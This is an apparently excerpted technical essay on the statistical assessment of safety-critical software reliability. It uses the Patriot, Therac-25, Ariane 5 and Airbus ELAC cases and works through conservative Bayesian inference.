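On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 Americans. A battery of Patriot air defence missiles was protecting the air base there but did not engage the Scud. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, traces the failure to a clock error that grew the longer the system ran without a restart.

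The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second and converted the count to seconds when it needed to predict a missile's position. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, and the computer cut it off after 24 binary digits. *The Patriot Missile Failure* gives the resulting error as about 0.000000095 seconds per count. The battery had been running for about 100 hours:

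100 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10 counts = 3,600,000 counts

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 seconds ≈ 0.34 seconds

The radar processed echoes only from a limited area, the *range gate*, around the position where it expected the missile to appear next. A timing error moved that area away from the missile. GAO calculates the effect as follows:

| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
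|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The last row implies a missile speed of about 2,000 metres a second. GAO elsewhere gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles an hour, which would make the shift about 575 metres.

The error could have been harmless, because tracking depends on the difference between two times, and nearly equal errors mostly cancel in the subtraction. Skeel (1992), in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, explains that programmers had written a more accurate conversion routine but had not inserted it everywhere it was needed. The program therefore subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, and the errors no longer cancelled.

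According to the Army's Patriot office, the system could not track a target once its range gate had shifted by half, which happened after about 20 hours of continuous operation. *q(c)* was roughly 0 before that point and roughly 1 afterwards, so the probability of failure depended almost entirely on how the operators used the system. A battery restarted every 8 hours would never reach 20 hours, whereas one restarted every 100 hours would be past that point for 80 per cent of attacks, if attacks were equally likely at any time. The designers had expected the system to stay in one place for only a few hours, but in Saudi Arabia the batteries generally stood in permanent positions.

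The 80 per cent figure covers only this fault. Skeel notes serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all, so a battery with a correct clock might also have failed to stop the missile.

### Checking a test record

An assessor who receives a clean test record should first ask where the profile came from. Records of real demands are the best source. Littlewood thinks representative testing is feasible in some industries and gives the examples of flight-control equipment and nuclear protection, where the Sizewell B software underwent extensive statistical tests after licensing. The Patriot's profile was based on an assumption. Israeli units used data recorders and found a 20 per cent shift after 8 hours, but American commanders had declined to use the recorders because they feared the devices might shut the system down. Army officials assumed that other users were not running the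 system for 8 hours at a time. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" but did not say how long. Corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

The assessor also needs a list of untested conditions. It should be compiled from the requirements and the hazard analysis, because a list based on the tests would miss whatever they omit. NATS says that its test manager and the supplier judged from experience that the testing was comprehensive, and that the combination that caused the failure would have been extremely difficult to predict. The CAA's panel points out that NATS's own design document had described the condition and that the supplier missed it during coding. The panel would have expected the supplier's tests, and then NATS's acceptance tests, to check that part of the design. The panel's argument is stronger, because testers could have noticed that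 a written rule about repeated waypoints had no test of its own without foreseeing all six attributes.

How testers judge the outputs also matters, because recording only a pass or fail can discard useful information. After 8 hours a Patriot could still track a Scud, so a test that recorded only success would have shown nothing wrong. Measuring the range gate would have shown a shift of 20 per cent. Because the shift grows in proportion to time, testers could then have calculated that it would reach 50 per cent at 20 hours. According to GAO, Army officials had the Israeli measurement of the shift two weeks before the attack but did not use it to calculate when the system would become ineffective.

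Reports of total test hours should also give the length of the longest uninterrupted run. Ten thousand one-hour tests of the Patriot would never have produced a shift of more than 7 metres, but a single 21-hour run would have exposed the fault. The Army carried out an endurance test after the war. If the system will run for longer in service than it did in any test, the assessor can ask for a longer test or set a limit on running time. For the Patriot, such a limit would have meant a restart of 60 to 90 seconds every few hours.

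## What operating history shows about the next version or setting

A widely used product can collect more failure-free hours in a year than its developers could ever run in a laboratory. But those hours come from one version in one setting, and an assessor usually has to judge something slightly different, such as an update, a new machine built around old code, or an old component in a new plant. *Proven in use* is the argument that people may trust a component because it has worked well in earlier service.

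### The hours required, and which hours count

IEC 61508, the international standard whose annex gives the figure of 3 billion hours, sorts safety functions into four *safety integrity levels* (SILs) and limits the probability of failure for each. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, argue that software inherits the limit of the function it helps to perform. They calculate the failure-free record that each limit requires:

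| Level | Limit per demand | Demands needed at 95 / 99 per cent confidence | Limit per hour | Hours needed at 95 / 99 per cent confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻¹ | 30 / 46 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 / 460,000 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻² | 300 / 460 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million / 4.6 million |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻³ | 3,000 / 4,600 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million / 46 million |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 / 46,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million / 460 million |

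Each level covers a tenfold range of failure rates, and these figures are for the upper limit of that range. The annex's figure of 3 billion hours is for the lower limit of SIL 4, 10⁻⁹ failures per hour.

The standard recommends development methods instead of requiring anyone to demonstrate the limit for the software itself. Ladkin and Littlewood know of very few cases in which assessors have received an adequate demonstration. Assessors have told Ladkin that many developers would like to enter the numbers from their service logs and read off a level.

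The numbers are meaningful only if the record comes from the same version, in the same use and environment. The record must also count only hours in which the function could have failed, and users must have noticed and reported any failures. Part 2 of the standard similarly accepts operating experience only for a specific configuration with a clearly restricted function, in conditions the same as or sufficiently close to the new ones. It excludes operation in which failures could have gone undetected or unreported.

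Miscounting operating hours can make a large difference. Suppose a supplier has 2,000 controllers that have each spent five years in service. That is 87.6 million hours in total, nearly twice the number required for SIL 3 at 99 per cent confidence. But if the controllers ran only half of the time, and the safety function was active for a tenth of their running time, only 4.4 million hours count, slightly fewer than the number required for SIL 2.

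Suppose also that users notice and report each failure with probability *r*. The chance of receiving no report in *t* hours is then e^(−*r*λ*t*), so *t* hours of operation count as only *r* · *t* hours of evidence. If users report one failure in ten, the 4.4 million hours count as 440,000, which is not quite enough for SIL 1. An assessor can make this correction only if *r* is known. If users cannot notice a type of failure, *r* is zero for that type, and a record of any length provides no evidence about it. Ladkin and Littlewood apply a stricter rule that the record must include every failure, even those hidden by another failure.

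### An operating system with 100 million hours

Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client who wants to run SIL 3 software on a real-time operating system, which is designed to respond within fixed times. The client has detailed logs of about 100 million hours in which the relevant continuous function never failed, more than twice the 46 million hours in the table.

The formulas treat a record as a series of independent runs. An operating system keeps data in memory while it works, so the only plausible run begins when the computer starts up and ends when it shuts down. The input to that run is everything the system received during that time, including the relative timing. Such a long sequence has very probably never occurred twice, and the logs cover only a tiny part of the possible sequences. Ladkin and Littlewood conclude that the client's figures are valid only if exactly the logged inputs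 occur again in the new application, and they cannot see how anyone could show that.

This conclusion goes further than the mathematics requires. No particular input has to recur, as long as the new application draws its inputs from the same distribution as the old one, as with random tests of a shutdown system. When demands are short and of a few known kinds, an engineer can compare how often each kind occurs in the two settings. If every input is a unique sequence lasting days or weeks, the engineer has no frequencies to compare, so the client's claim still fails.

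Even a restart may not make runs independent. Linux does not clear part of its working memory at start-up, so something from each run is left over for the next. It uses the contents of that memory to generate random numbers. Ladkin and Littlewood repeat a story about a programmer who cleared the memory, after which the random-number generator stopped working effectively.

Software with a memory can still qualify if it regularly returns to a known state. A controller that reacts to a rapid rise in temperature has to store recent readings, but an assessor can treat the series of readings since the last reset as one input.

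Ladkin and Littlewood also require the old and new input distributions to be identical, not merely similar. For example, some software has a maintenance mode in which it stops performing its critical function, and a particular combination of inputs switches that mode on. The maintainers know the combination, but a customer may not, and the service record usually excludes time spent in that mode. If the combination occurs in the customer's application, the software will fail there despite its clean record.

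A bound shows how much such a difference matters. Let ε be the share of demands in the new setting that are of kinds missing from the old record, and suppose that the other demands keep their relative frequencies. In the worst case, the software fails on every new kind of demand, so

pfd(new) ≤ (1 − ε) · pfd(old) + ε

If the old pfd was 10⁻⁴ and the maintenance combination makes up one demand in 1,000, the new pfd can be as high as 0.0011, eleven times the old figure. The distributions can differ if the difference is small compared with the target. The strictest targets are so small that the distributions must be nearly identical.

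Engineers may also be unaware of a difference between the old conditions and the new ones. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developer assured assessors that it did not depend on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended. A service record from places with good GPS reception would not have shown this dependence.

### Therac-25 and the failures that nobody counted

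The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and some of them died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from correspondence, court papers and regulators' files.

The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired a far stronger electron beam at a target mounted on a turntable. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was in its electron position, the beam reached the patient directly. On an earlier model, the Therac-20, independent hardware circuits prevented this. In the Therac-25, AECL reused software from its earlier machines but left out some of the hardware protection and relied on the software instead.

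The Therac-20 had the same software fault as its successor, the Therac-25. After the Therac-25 accidents, a physicist at the University of Chicago investigated why fuses blew on a Therac-20 whenever a new class of students began to use it. The students typed in treatment settings in unusual ways and triggered the fault, and the hardware then stopped the beam. The Therac-20's record of safe treatments was therefore evidence about the software and interlocks together. Users had noticed the blown fuses, but nobody had counted them as dangerous software failures.

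The Therac-25 at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, had treated more than 500 patients over two years. On 21 March 1986, an experienced operator typed "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons and corrected the entry within a few seconds. The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets and could miss a correction completed in that time. The turntable moved to its electron position, but the beam stayed at X-ray strength, and the patient received an overdose. The screen showed only "Malfunction 54". The operator was used to harmless interruptions and pressed the key to proceed, which gave the patient a second overdose. The patient died five months later.

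Another patient at the same centre received a fatal overdose on 11 April. The hospital's physicist and the operator then worked out how to reproduce the malfunction, and found that it depended on the speed of data entry. Operators enter data faster with practice, so the timing that triggers the malfunction becomes more common the longer a machine is in service. Early treatments are therefore a poor guide to the safety of later ones, even at the same hospital and with the same software.

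By then, AECL had received several warnings. After the first overdose, in Marietta, Georgia, the hospital's physicist asked whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it out, and AECL's engineers said it could not. After the second, in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL could not reproduce the fault. It suspected a switch that sensed the turntable's position, so it changed the design and claimed that this made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. When a hospital in Yakima, Washington, reported an injury, AECL answered that neither the machine nor an operator's mistake could have caused it. After the first accident at Tyler, AECL told the hospital that it knew of no overexposures.

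Each reply left the official record showing fewer problems than the machine had. *r* was low partly because the manufacturer rejected reports it received. When hospitals asked about earlier accidents, the manufacturer then cited the clean record to reassure them.

AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors on the grounds that testing and field use had reduced them. It allowed for random computer errors from causes such as alpha particles, and put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹. Leveson later wrote that the software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone. Even an accurate record of that length would have been far too short to show that the software was safe. At 95 per cent confidence, 30,000 treatments without an overdose would show only that the overdose rate was no higher than about one in 10,000. At that rate,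 the eleven machines in service would have caused about eight overdoses a year if each gave 30 treatments a day for 250 days a year.

### Ariane 5 and a different trajectory

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the report of an inquiry board set up by the European and French space agencies, traced the loss to software reused from Ariane 4. The software had a sound record on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 flew a different trajectory.

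The software belonged to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's position and movement. One of its functions aligned the system before launch and had no use after lift-off. On Ariane 4, engineers kept it running for about 50 seconds after the system entered flight mode, so that a countdown stopped in its last seconds could resume without a new alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. This feature was useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the function. The board presumed that engineers kept the function because they thought it unwise to change software that had worked well on Ariane 4.

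During alignment, the software converted a number related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format into a 16-bit one, which cannot hold values above 32,767. The programmers had identified seven variables that could cause an error in such a conversion. To limit the computer's workload, they protected only four, because they believed the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of the horizontal value on Ariane 4, but horizontal velocity built up five times as fast on Ariane 5.

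About 37 seconds after the main engine ignited, the value became too large, and the backup unit shut down. The active unit, which ran the same software, shut down one 72-millisecond cycle later. It sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits. The rocket turned sharply, and aerodynamic forces began to tear it apart. The alignment function was due to stop about ten seconds later.

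If the software had flown on 50 Ariane 4 launches without failing, the failure-free formula would put its failure probability on an Ariane 4 launch below 5.8 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. But every Ariane 5 launch follows the new kind of trajectory, so ε is 1 and the bound for the new setting is also 1. The Ariane 4 record therefore provides no evidence that this conversion will work on Ariane 5.

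Some of the Ariane 4 record might have been relevant to parts of the software that velocity did not affect, but someone would have had to identify those parts. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the system's requirements. They also decided not to include the real inertial units in the full flight simulations, partly because they considered the units fully qualified. The board found that suppliers could have exposed the fault by testing the units with simulated Ariane 5 movements. One such test would have been better evidence than any number of further Ariane 4 launches.

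### The Airbus recall of November 2025

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230, an Airbus A320 flying from Cancun to Newark, pitched down in smooth air at 35,000 feet. According to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, from the French air accident investigation agency BEA, the movement lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. Press accounts such as Dawn's (2025) described a sharp loss of altitude, but the independent website NTSB Reports (2025), in its account of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation, puts the loss at about 100 feet. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa.

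The suspected cause was the elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which help control the aircraft's pitch and roll. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* quotes a report in which the airline identified the second of the two ELACs as the cause and replaced it. The BEA says the movement probably occurred while control was switching between the ELACs.

On 28 November Airbus told airlines to remove software version L104 from one type of ELAC. Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025) reports that this type was vulnerable to solar flares when running L104. In the worst case, the elevator could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. Earlier software for the same hardware did not have this vulnerability, so airlines had to return to version L103+. *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025), from the European regulator EASA, required the change before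 each affected aircraft's next flight, except for a few flights without passengers to reach a maintenance base.

Estimates of the number of aircraft affected vary. Fortune's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025) put it at about 6,000. In the United States, FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) counted 2,007 aircraft of the types covered, but only about 550 had the configuration that might require work. For many aircraft the work was small. Airbus allowed three hours of labour, and ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* says the software fix essentially reversed a recent update.

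If Airbus's analysis is right, the A320's long service history was poor evidence about L104, because that version introduced the vulnerability. The update was evidently meant to improve safety, since the modification that installed it was titled "Supporting Safety Beyond Standard". L104 also could not have quickly built up enough history of its own. If 6,000 aircraft had each flown with it for 3,300 hours in a year without a catastrophic failure, the total of about 20 million hours would support an upper limit on the catastrophic failure rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at 95 per cent confidence, 150 times looser than the airliner target of 10⁻⁹.

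The role of radiation in the JetBlue incident is less certain than the headlines implied. Airbus (2025) said publicly that analysis of a recent event had revealed that intense solar radiation might corrupt flight-control data. A high-energy particle can do this by flipping a single bit in a chip. Twenty years earlier, Ladkin (2005) had asked developers in *Taking Software Seriously* whether their programs would still work if an alpha particle flipped a bit in the memory that held them.

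There was no unusual solar activity on the day of the JetBlue incident. Keith Ryden and Clive Dyer, in the University of Surrey's *Expert comment* (2025), called Airbus's reference to intense radiation puzzling, because the aircraft would have met only normal levels for its altitude. A large solar event occurred twelve days later, on 11 November. By their model, radiation at cruising altitude then briefly reached almost ten times the normal level. Matthew Owens, a space physicist quoted in Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?*, said nobody yet knew whether a particle had caused the incident.

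Radiation could still have caused the incident at normal levels, because one particle can be enough and some are always present at that altitude. But normal levels weaken the claim that intense solar radiation was responsible. The NTSB account lists a concern with the ELAC software design as a possible contributing factor, does not mention radiation, and says the investigation is still open. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency directive in July 2026, also lists an ELAC malfunction as only a possible contributing factor and does not mention radiation. Airbus has reported that L104 is vulnerable to radiation, but no investigator has established that radiation caused the incident.

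Returning to L103+ was still a sensible precaution. Airbus had an engineering reason to think the older version lacked the vulnerability, so it did not have to rely on that version's clean record alone. That record would be weak evidence about extreme radiation. Ryden and Dyer mention a 1956 event 100 times more intense than the one in November 2025, but it happened about thirty years before the first A320 flew. Going back to an old version is also a change, and EASA's later directive required operators to amend the flight manuals of the affected aircraft.

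### Deciding how much history to carry over

After a change, an assessor can work through the following steps:

1. Write down the hazard, and list every difference between the old and new systems. The list should include hardware, users, running times and protections that engineers have removed, as well as the code.
2. Recount the old record. Keep only the hours or demands in which the function could have failed, and reduce them if users would have missed or not reported some failures.
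3. Estimate ε, the share of future demands that the old record does not cover or that the change could affect. A proof that the change leaves certain outputs untouched can reduce this share. If nobody can justify a smaller figure, ε is 1, as it normally is after engineers retrain a neural network.
4. Put ε into the bound above, and compare the result with the claim.
5. If the result is too high, test the uncovered demands separately or restrict the system to its old conditions.

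Suppose a plant's shutdown software has handled 46,050 demands without failing, which supports a pfd of 10⁻⁴ at 99 per cent confidence. The operators of a second plant want to use the same version, but one in 500 demands there is of a new kind. The bound rises to 0.0021, about twenty times the claim, because the software might fail on every demand of the new kind. Testing the new kind separately can lower the bound, but the old kinds already account for almost all of the 10⁻⁴. To support the same claim at the second plant, the software would also have to handle 46,050 demands of the new kind without failing.

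If the old record were twice as long, it would support a pfd of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and leave about half of the allowance for the new kind of demand. The software could then fail on up to 2.5 per cent of the new demands without breaking the claim, and 182 failure-free tests would be enough to support that limit. Each of the two bounds has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, so the combined claim has a confidence of at least 98 per cent.

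## Combining test results with other grounds for confidence

A year of flying by 6,000 airliners is 150 times too little to show that flight-control software meets its reliability target, and most software has a much shorter record. Any justified confidence that such software meets its target must therefore rest mostly on evidence other than its tests and service history. Engineers usually also know how simple the design is, how thoroughly reviewers checked the code, and how earlier products from the same team turned out.

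Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the Risk due to Software Faults*, describe two extreme views of critical software. Supporters of the "statistical" view want reliability claims to be inferred from realistic testing or operation, while "perfectionists" want convincing signs that the software has no faults. Bayesian statistics can use both kinds of evidence by putting what the assessor knows before the test into the prior. But a full prior gives a probability for every possible value of the probability of failure on demand (pfd), and nobody has evidence for that much detail. Treating every pfd as equally likely may seem neutral, but it implies only a 1 in 10,000 chance that the pfd is below 10⁻⁴.

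### Reasoning from the worst prior

*Conservative Bayesian inference* (CBI) asks the assessor for much less. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, introduced the method, which has four steps:

1. State only the beliefs about the pfd that the evidence can justify.
2. Consider every prior distribution that agrees with those beliefs.
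3. Update these priors on the test results, and find the one that gives the worst answer to the question at hand.
4. Report that answer.

Suppose an expert is 99 per cent confident that the pfd is below 0.0005 and will say nothing more. Before any testing, the worst prior puts 99 per cent of the probability at 0.0005 and the other 1 per cent on software that always fails. The probability of failure on the next demand is then

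0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.010495

which is about twenty times the expert's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the 1 per cent of doubt. To reach 0.001 in this way, the expert would need 99.91 per cent confidence in a pfd below 10⁻⁴.

Fifty failure-free demands improve the result considerably. Software that always fails could not have passed them, so the worst prior now has its 1 per cent at a pfd of about 0.02, and the probability of failure on the next demand falls to 0.000573. Further testing cannot bring that probability below 0.0005, because the other 99 per cent of the worst prior stays at exactly that value. An expert who wants a lower probability has to justify another belief.

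### An example with possible perfection

One such belief concerns the *probability of perfection*, the assessor's confidence that the software contains no fault that could cause the failure in question. Bishop and colleagues expect experts to find this easier to judge than a very small pfd. An expert may have reasons to think that a simple, formally verified program is completely correct, but experts are known to be poor at estimating the extreme ends of probability distributions.

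Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, combine this belief with test results. Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent confident that the software has no relevant fault, has seen *n* failure-free demands, and wants to know the chance of *n* more. If the software is faulty, it has some unknown pfd, *p*. Let *x* = (1 − *p*)ⁿ be the chance that it passes *n* demands anyway, so that *x*² is its chance of passing 2*n*. Then

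P(*n* further demands without failure) = (0.9 + 0.1*x*²) / (0.9 + 0.1*x*)

The assessor has no justified belief about *p*, so *x* can lie anywhere from 0 to 1. At 0 the tests would have exposed the fault, and at 1 the fault never causes a failure, so the fraction equals 1 at both ends. Its lowest value lies between them, where the derivative is zero:

*x*² + 18*x* − 9 = 0, which gives *x* ≈ 0.487 and a probability of 0.974

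The assessor can therefore be at least 97.4 per cent confident of *n* further failure-free demands, compared with 50 per cent for the observer with no prior knowledge. If *n* is 46,050, the worst-case value of *p* is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵. Software with that pfd has a nearly even chance of passing the tests and about an even chance of failing in the next 46,050 demands.

For a probability of perfection θ, the worst case for *n* further demands is 2√θ / (1 + √θ). The same method gives figures for a future ten times as long as the test:

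| Confidence in perfection before the test | Chance of *n* further demands without failure | Chance of 10*n* further demands |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | at least 48.1 per cent | at least 15.7 per cent |
| 50 per cent | at least 82.8 per cent | at least 59.6 per cent |
| 70 per cent | at least 91.1 per cent | at least 77.0 per cent |
| 90 per cent | at least 97.4 per cent | at least 92.7 per cent |
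| 99 per cent | at least 99.7 per cent | at least 99.3 per cent |

If θ is the assessor's probability that the software is perfect, the chance of no failure over any period is at least θ, because perfect software never fails. The flight-control target implies roughly a 90 per cent chance that a fleet completes its service life without a catastrophe, so 90 per cent confidence that the software is perfect would be enough to reach that figure before any testing.

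A system with a failure rate of exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour is very unlikely to fail in its first year, whereas a possibly perfect system has a 10 per cent chance of containing a fault that could cause a crash in its first week. Testing reduces this early risk only slowly. After 10,000 failure-free hours, the worst-case chance of failure on the next ten-hour flight is still about 4 × 10⁻⁵, roughly 4,000 times what the target allows.

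### What could justify 90 per cent

Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-Based Systems*, defines perfection as never failing in a specific operating environment and considers it possible for sufficiently simple software. Under this definition, Ariane 4's alignment software may have been perfect for Ariane 4's trajectory without being perfect for another rocket's. Zhao also notes that "probability of perfection" can mean either a property of a population, such as the share of a team's products that have no faults, or an assessor's confidence that a particular program is perfect.

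A good history with similar products can support that confidence, and *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* develops this approach. If 29 comparable products from the same process all proved fault-free, an assessor could be 95 per cent confident that the process produces fault-free software at least 90 per cent of the time, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. In practice, assessors can observe only that a product has not failed, which does not rule out rare faults like those Adams recorded.

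Formal proof is stronger evidence, but it leaves some doubt about the proving software and the specification. Zhao models these doubts separately. The specification is often the bigger worry. A flawless proof that the A320's braking logic met its specification would not have prevented the accident at Warsaw, so a proof has to show that the software cannot cause the hazard.

### When the record contains a failure

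If the software fails even once, the chance of future success guaranteed by the calculation above falls to zero. The assessor stated only that the software was either perfect or faulty to an unknown degree. A failure rules out perfection, and the worst prior can put all the remaining probability on software that fails almost every time. Such software would hardly ever produce a record with many successes, but it is the only possibility left in that prior.

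In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) do the Bayesian calculation with every prior that agrees with the assessor's stated beliefs. The assessor states these beliefs by dividing the possible pfds into intervals and giving each interval a probability. Salako and Muhammad prove that the worst prior puts each interval's probability on a single point, and they give equations for finding the points. To obtain a useful result after a failure, the assessor needs at least three intervals and evidence that the software is probably very reliable though not perfect.

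They also measure how much unjustified confidence an ordinary prior adds. They take the prior that treats all pfds as equally likely and keep only the probabilities it gives to three intervals, divided at 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴. For a 99 per cent chance of surviving the next 46 demands, the full prior requires 4,602 failure-free demands, while the three probabilities alone require 46,861. If the record includes one failure, the totals are 9,229 and 52,320. The full prior requires over 40,000 fewer demands in each case because it includes details that the three probabilities do not support.

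The worst-case prior for one question may not be the worst case for another. Bishop and colleagues warn against using the worst-case probability of failure on the next demand to calculate the chance of surviving a thousand demands. The assessor has to search again for the prior that is worst for that second calculation.

### Tests that may pass or fail together

These calculations also assume that test outcomes are independent. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) allow the assessor some doubt about this. Their model adds a second unknown, the probability that one failure will follow another. In the extreme case, every test in a series has the same outcome, so software with a pfd of 0.01 has a 99 per cent chance of passing them all, however many tests there are. Something like this could happen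 if the test generator produces only easy demands, or if the oracle misses failures.

Suppose an assessor is 75 per cent confident that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁵ and 5 per cent confident that outcomes tend to repeat. The worst prior puts the 75 per cent at exactly 10⁻⁵. It puts the other 25 per cent just above 10⁻⁴, including the 5 per cent, for which all outcomes are the same. Confidence that the pfd is no higher than 10⁻⁴ then changes as follows:

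| Failure-free tests | Worst-case confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0 per cent |
| 10,000 | 84.6 per cent |
| 40,000 | 90.4 per cent |
| 100,000 | 84.7 per cent |
| 300,000 | 42.8 per cent |
| 500,000 | 9.2 per cent |

As failure-free tests accumulate, confidence rises at first because they rule out bad software whose failures are independent. It then falls because even good software, with a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁵, would probably have failed by that point, so a faulty test method becomes the more likely explanation for the clean record. Salako and Zhao prove that worst-case confidence in their model eventually falls towards zero if the assessor gives repeated outcomes any nonzero probability.

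Part of this fall comes from the method's pessimism, since the assessor never ruled out a pfd far below 10⁻⁵. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), by the same authors, shows that confidence does not collapse if the software might be perfect, although it reaches a ceiling. With 70 per cent confidence in perfection and 5 per cent in repeated outcomes, the ceiling is about 93 per cent. More tests of the same kind cannot show whether the software is perfect or the tests never detect its failures.

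A small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly raise the bound on the probability of failure on demand (pfd). In one example, the software cannot be perfect and has passed 100,000 tests. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, the 99 per cent bound on the pfd is 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. If the assessor allows a 0.35 per cent chance that outcomes tend to repeat, the bound is 0.1, about 2,000 times higher. An assessor should therefore settle such doubts before paying for a long test.

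An assessor can eventually be more confident after a few failures than after none, because a mix of successes and failures rules out the possibility that all tests have the same outcome. Worst-case confidence can then rise towards certainty, but this takes much more testing, and each further failure increases the amount needed. However, worst-case confidence stays at zero if the failures are isolated and the assessor initially has at least as much confidence that outcomes repeat as that the software is very reliable. Testers can check the oracle without waiting for a real failure by planting known faults in a copy of the software and seeing whether the oracle reports them.

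### Failure records without enough detail

The record may leave out information that matters. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that checks a self-driving car's planned movements and either allows them or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a danger. A coarse log records that a failure occurred but not which kind.

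In the first scenario, the assessor starts with 90 per cent confidence that the monitor fails in at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its decisions, and wants 95 per cent confidence in a looser limit. If there are no failures, the assessor needs the same number of successful decisions whether the log is coarse or detailed.

In the second scenario, the monitor fails once after reaching the 95 per cent level, and the assessor calculates how many further successes would restore that level. If the failure comes after about 9 × 10¹¹ decisions, an assessor who knows the type of failure needs about 10¹³ more. An assessor with the coarse log calculates a figure about a thousand times smaller. The assessor with less information therefore reaches the more optimistic conclusion, even though both use the worst prior.

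The detailed calculation is stricter because it treats each type of failure separately. Suppose the monitor missed a danger. The assessor's beliefs may be consistent with a prior in which accurate monitors almost never miss dangers and nearly all their failures are unnecessary interventions. Under that prior, one missed danger is strong evidence that the monitor is not accurate. The figure of 10¹³ assumes that each type of failure has a probability of at least 10⁻¹⁵. If the assessor can justify a lower limit only for the two types combined, no number of later successes is enough.

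CBI guarantees a worst-case answer only for the evidence and statistical model the assessor supplies. If the log doesn't show which of the two types each failure was, the assessor can restore the guarantee by repeating the calculation for every possible split of the failures between the types and reporting the lowest result. The targets in these scenarios are illustrative. At ten decisions a second, one car would need about 2,900 years to make 9 × 10¹¹ decisions.

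### Changed versions and growing deployments

The worst-case bound for a changed system assumed that the software fails on every demand the old record does not cover. An assessor who has reason to think the new version is at least as good as the old one can do better. If the old record gives 99 per cent confidence that the old version met its limit, and the assessor is 90 per cent confident that the new version is no worse, then the new version meets the limit with a probability of at least

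0.99 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.89

Even a perfect old record could not raise this confidence above 90 per cent. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) finds a similar ceiling for a self-driving vehicle that moves to a new environment. After 200 failure-free scenarios there, worst-case confidence is 84.4 per cent without earlier evidence and about 89.9 per cent with 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old environment. More old evidence adds little, because the remaining doubt is about how the two environments compare.

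That comparison needs its own evidence, because an update can introduce a new weakness, as NATS and Airbus both found.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini apply CBI to deployment through a method they call *confidence bootstrapping*. As Salako and Muhammad (2026) summarise it, operators begin with a small deployment and use its safe operation to justify a larger one. At each stage, they calculate a worst-case chance of no failure over a limited future period.

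The table for possible perfection shows how this could work. Suppose operators are 90 per cent confident in perfection and have seen 1,000 failure-free hours. The chance of a failure is at most 2.6 per cent over the next 1,000 hours, but can be as high as 7.3 per cent over the next 10,000. By doubling the total operating hours at each stage, they could pass 100 million hours in 17 stages, with a risk of at most 2.6 per cent in each.

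When a deployment grows slowly, a fault that causes frequent failures will probably appear while few units are in service, and operators can then stop. Slow growth does not make the software less likely to contain a fault. The first stage has no operating record, so the risk to the people exposed to it depends entirely on the prior. A small deployment may also miss conditions that a larger one will meet, such as snow if the first vehicles all run in a desert city.

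### Whether the prior is only an opinion

A sceptic can object that the 90 per cent is an opinion, and that writing it as a number does not make it evidence. The table for possible perfection shows that the results depend on it. The method is conservative only in the sense that it finds the worst case among priors that agree with the stated belief, so if that belief is too optimistic, the results can be too.

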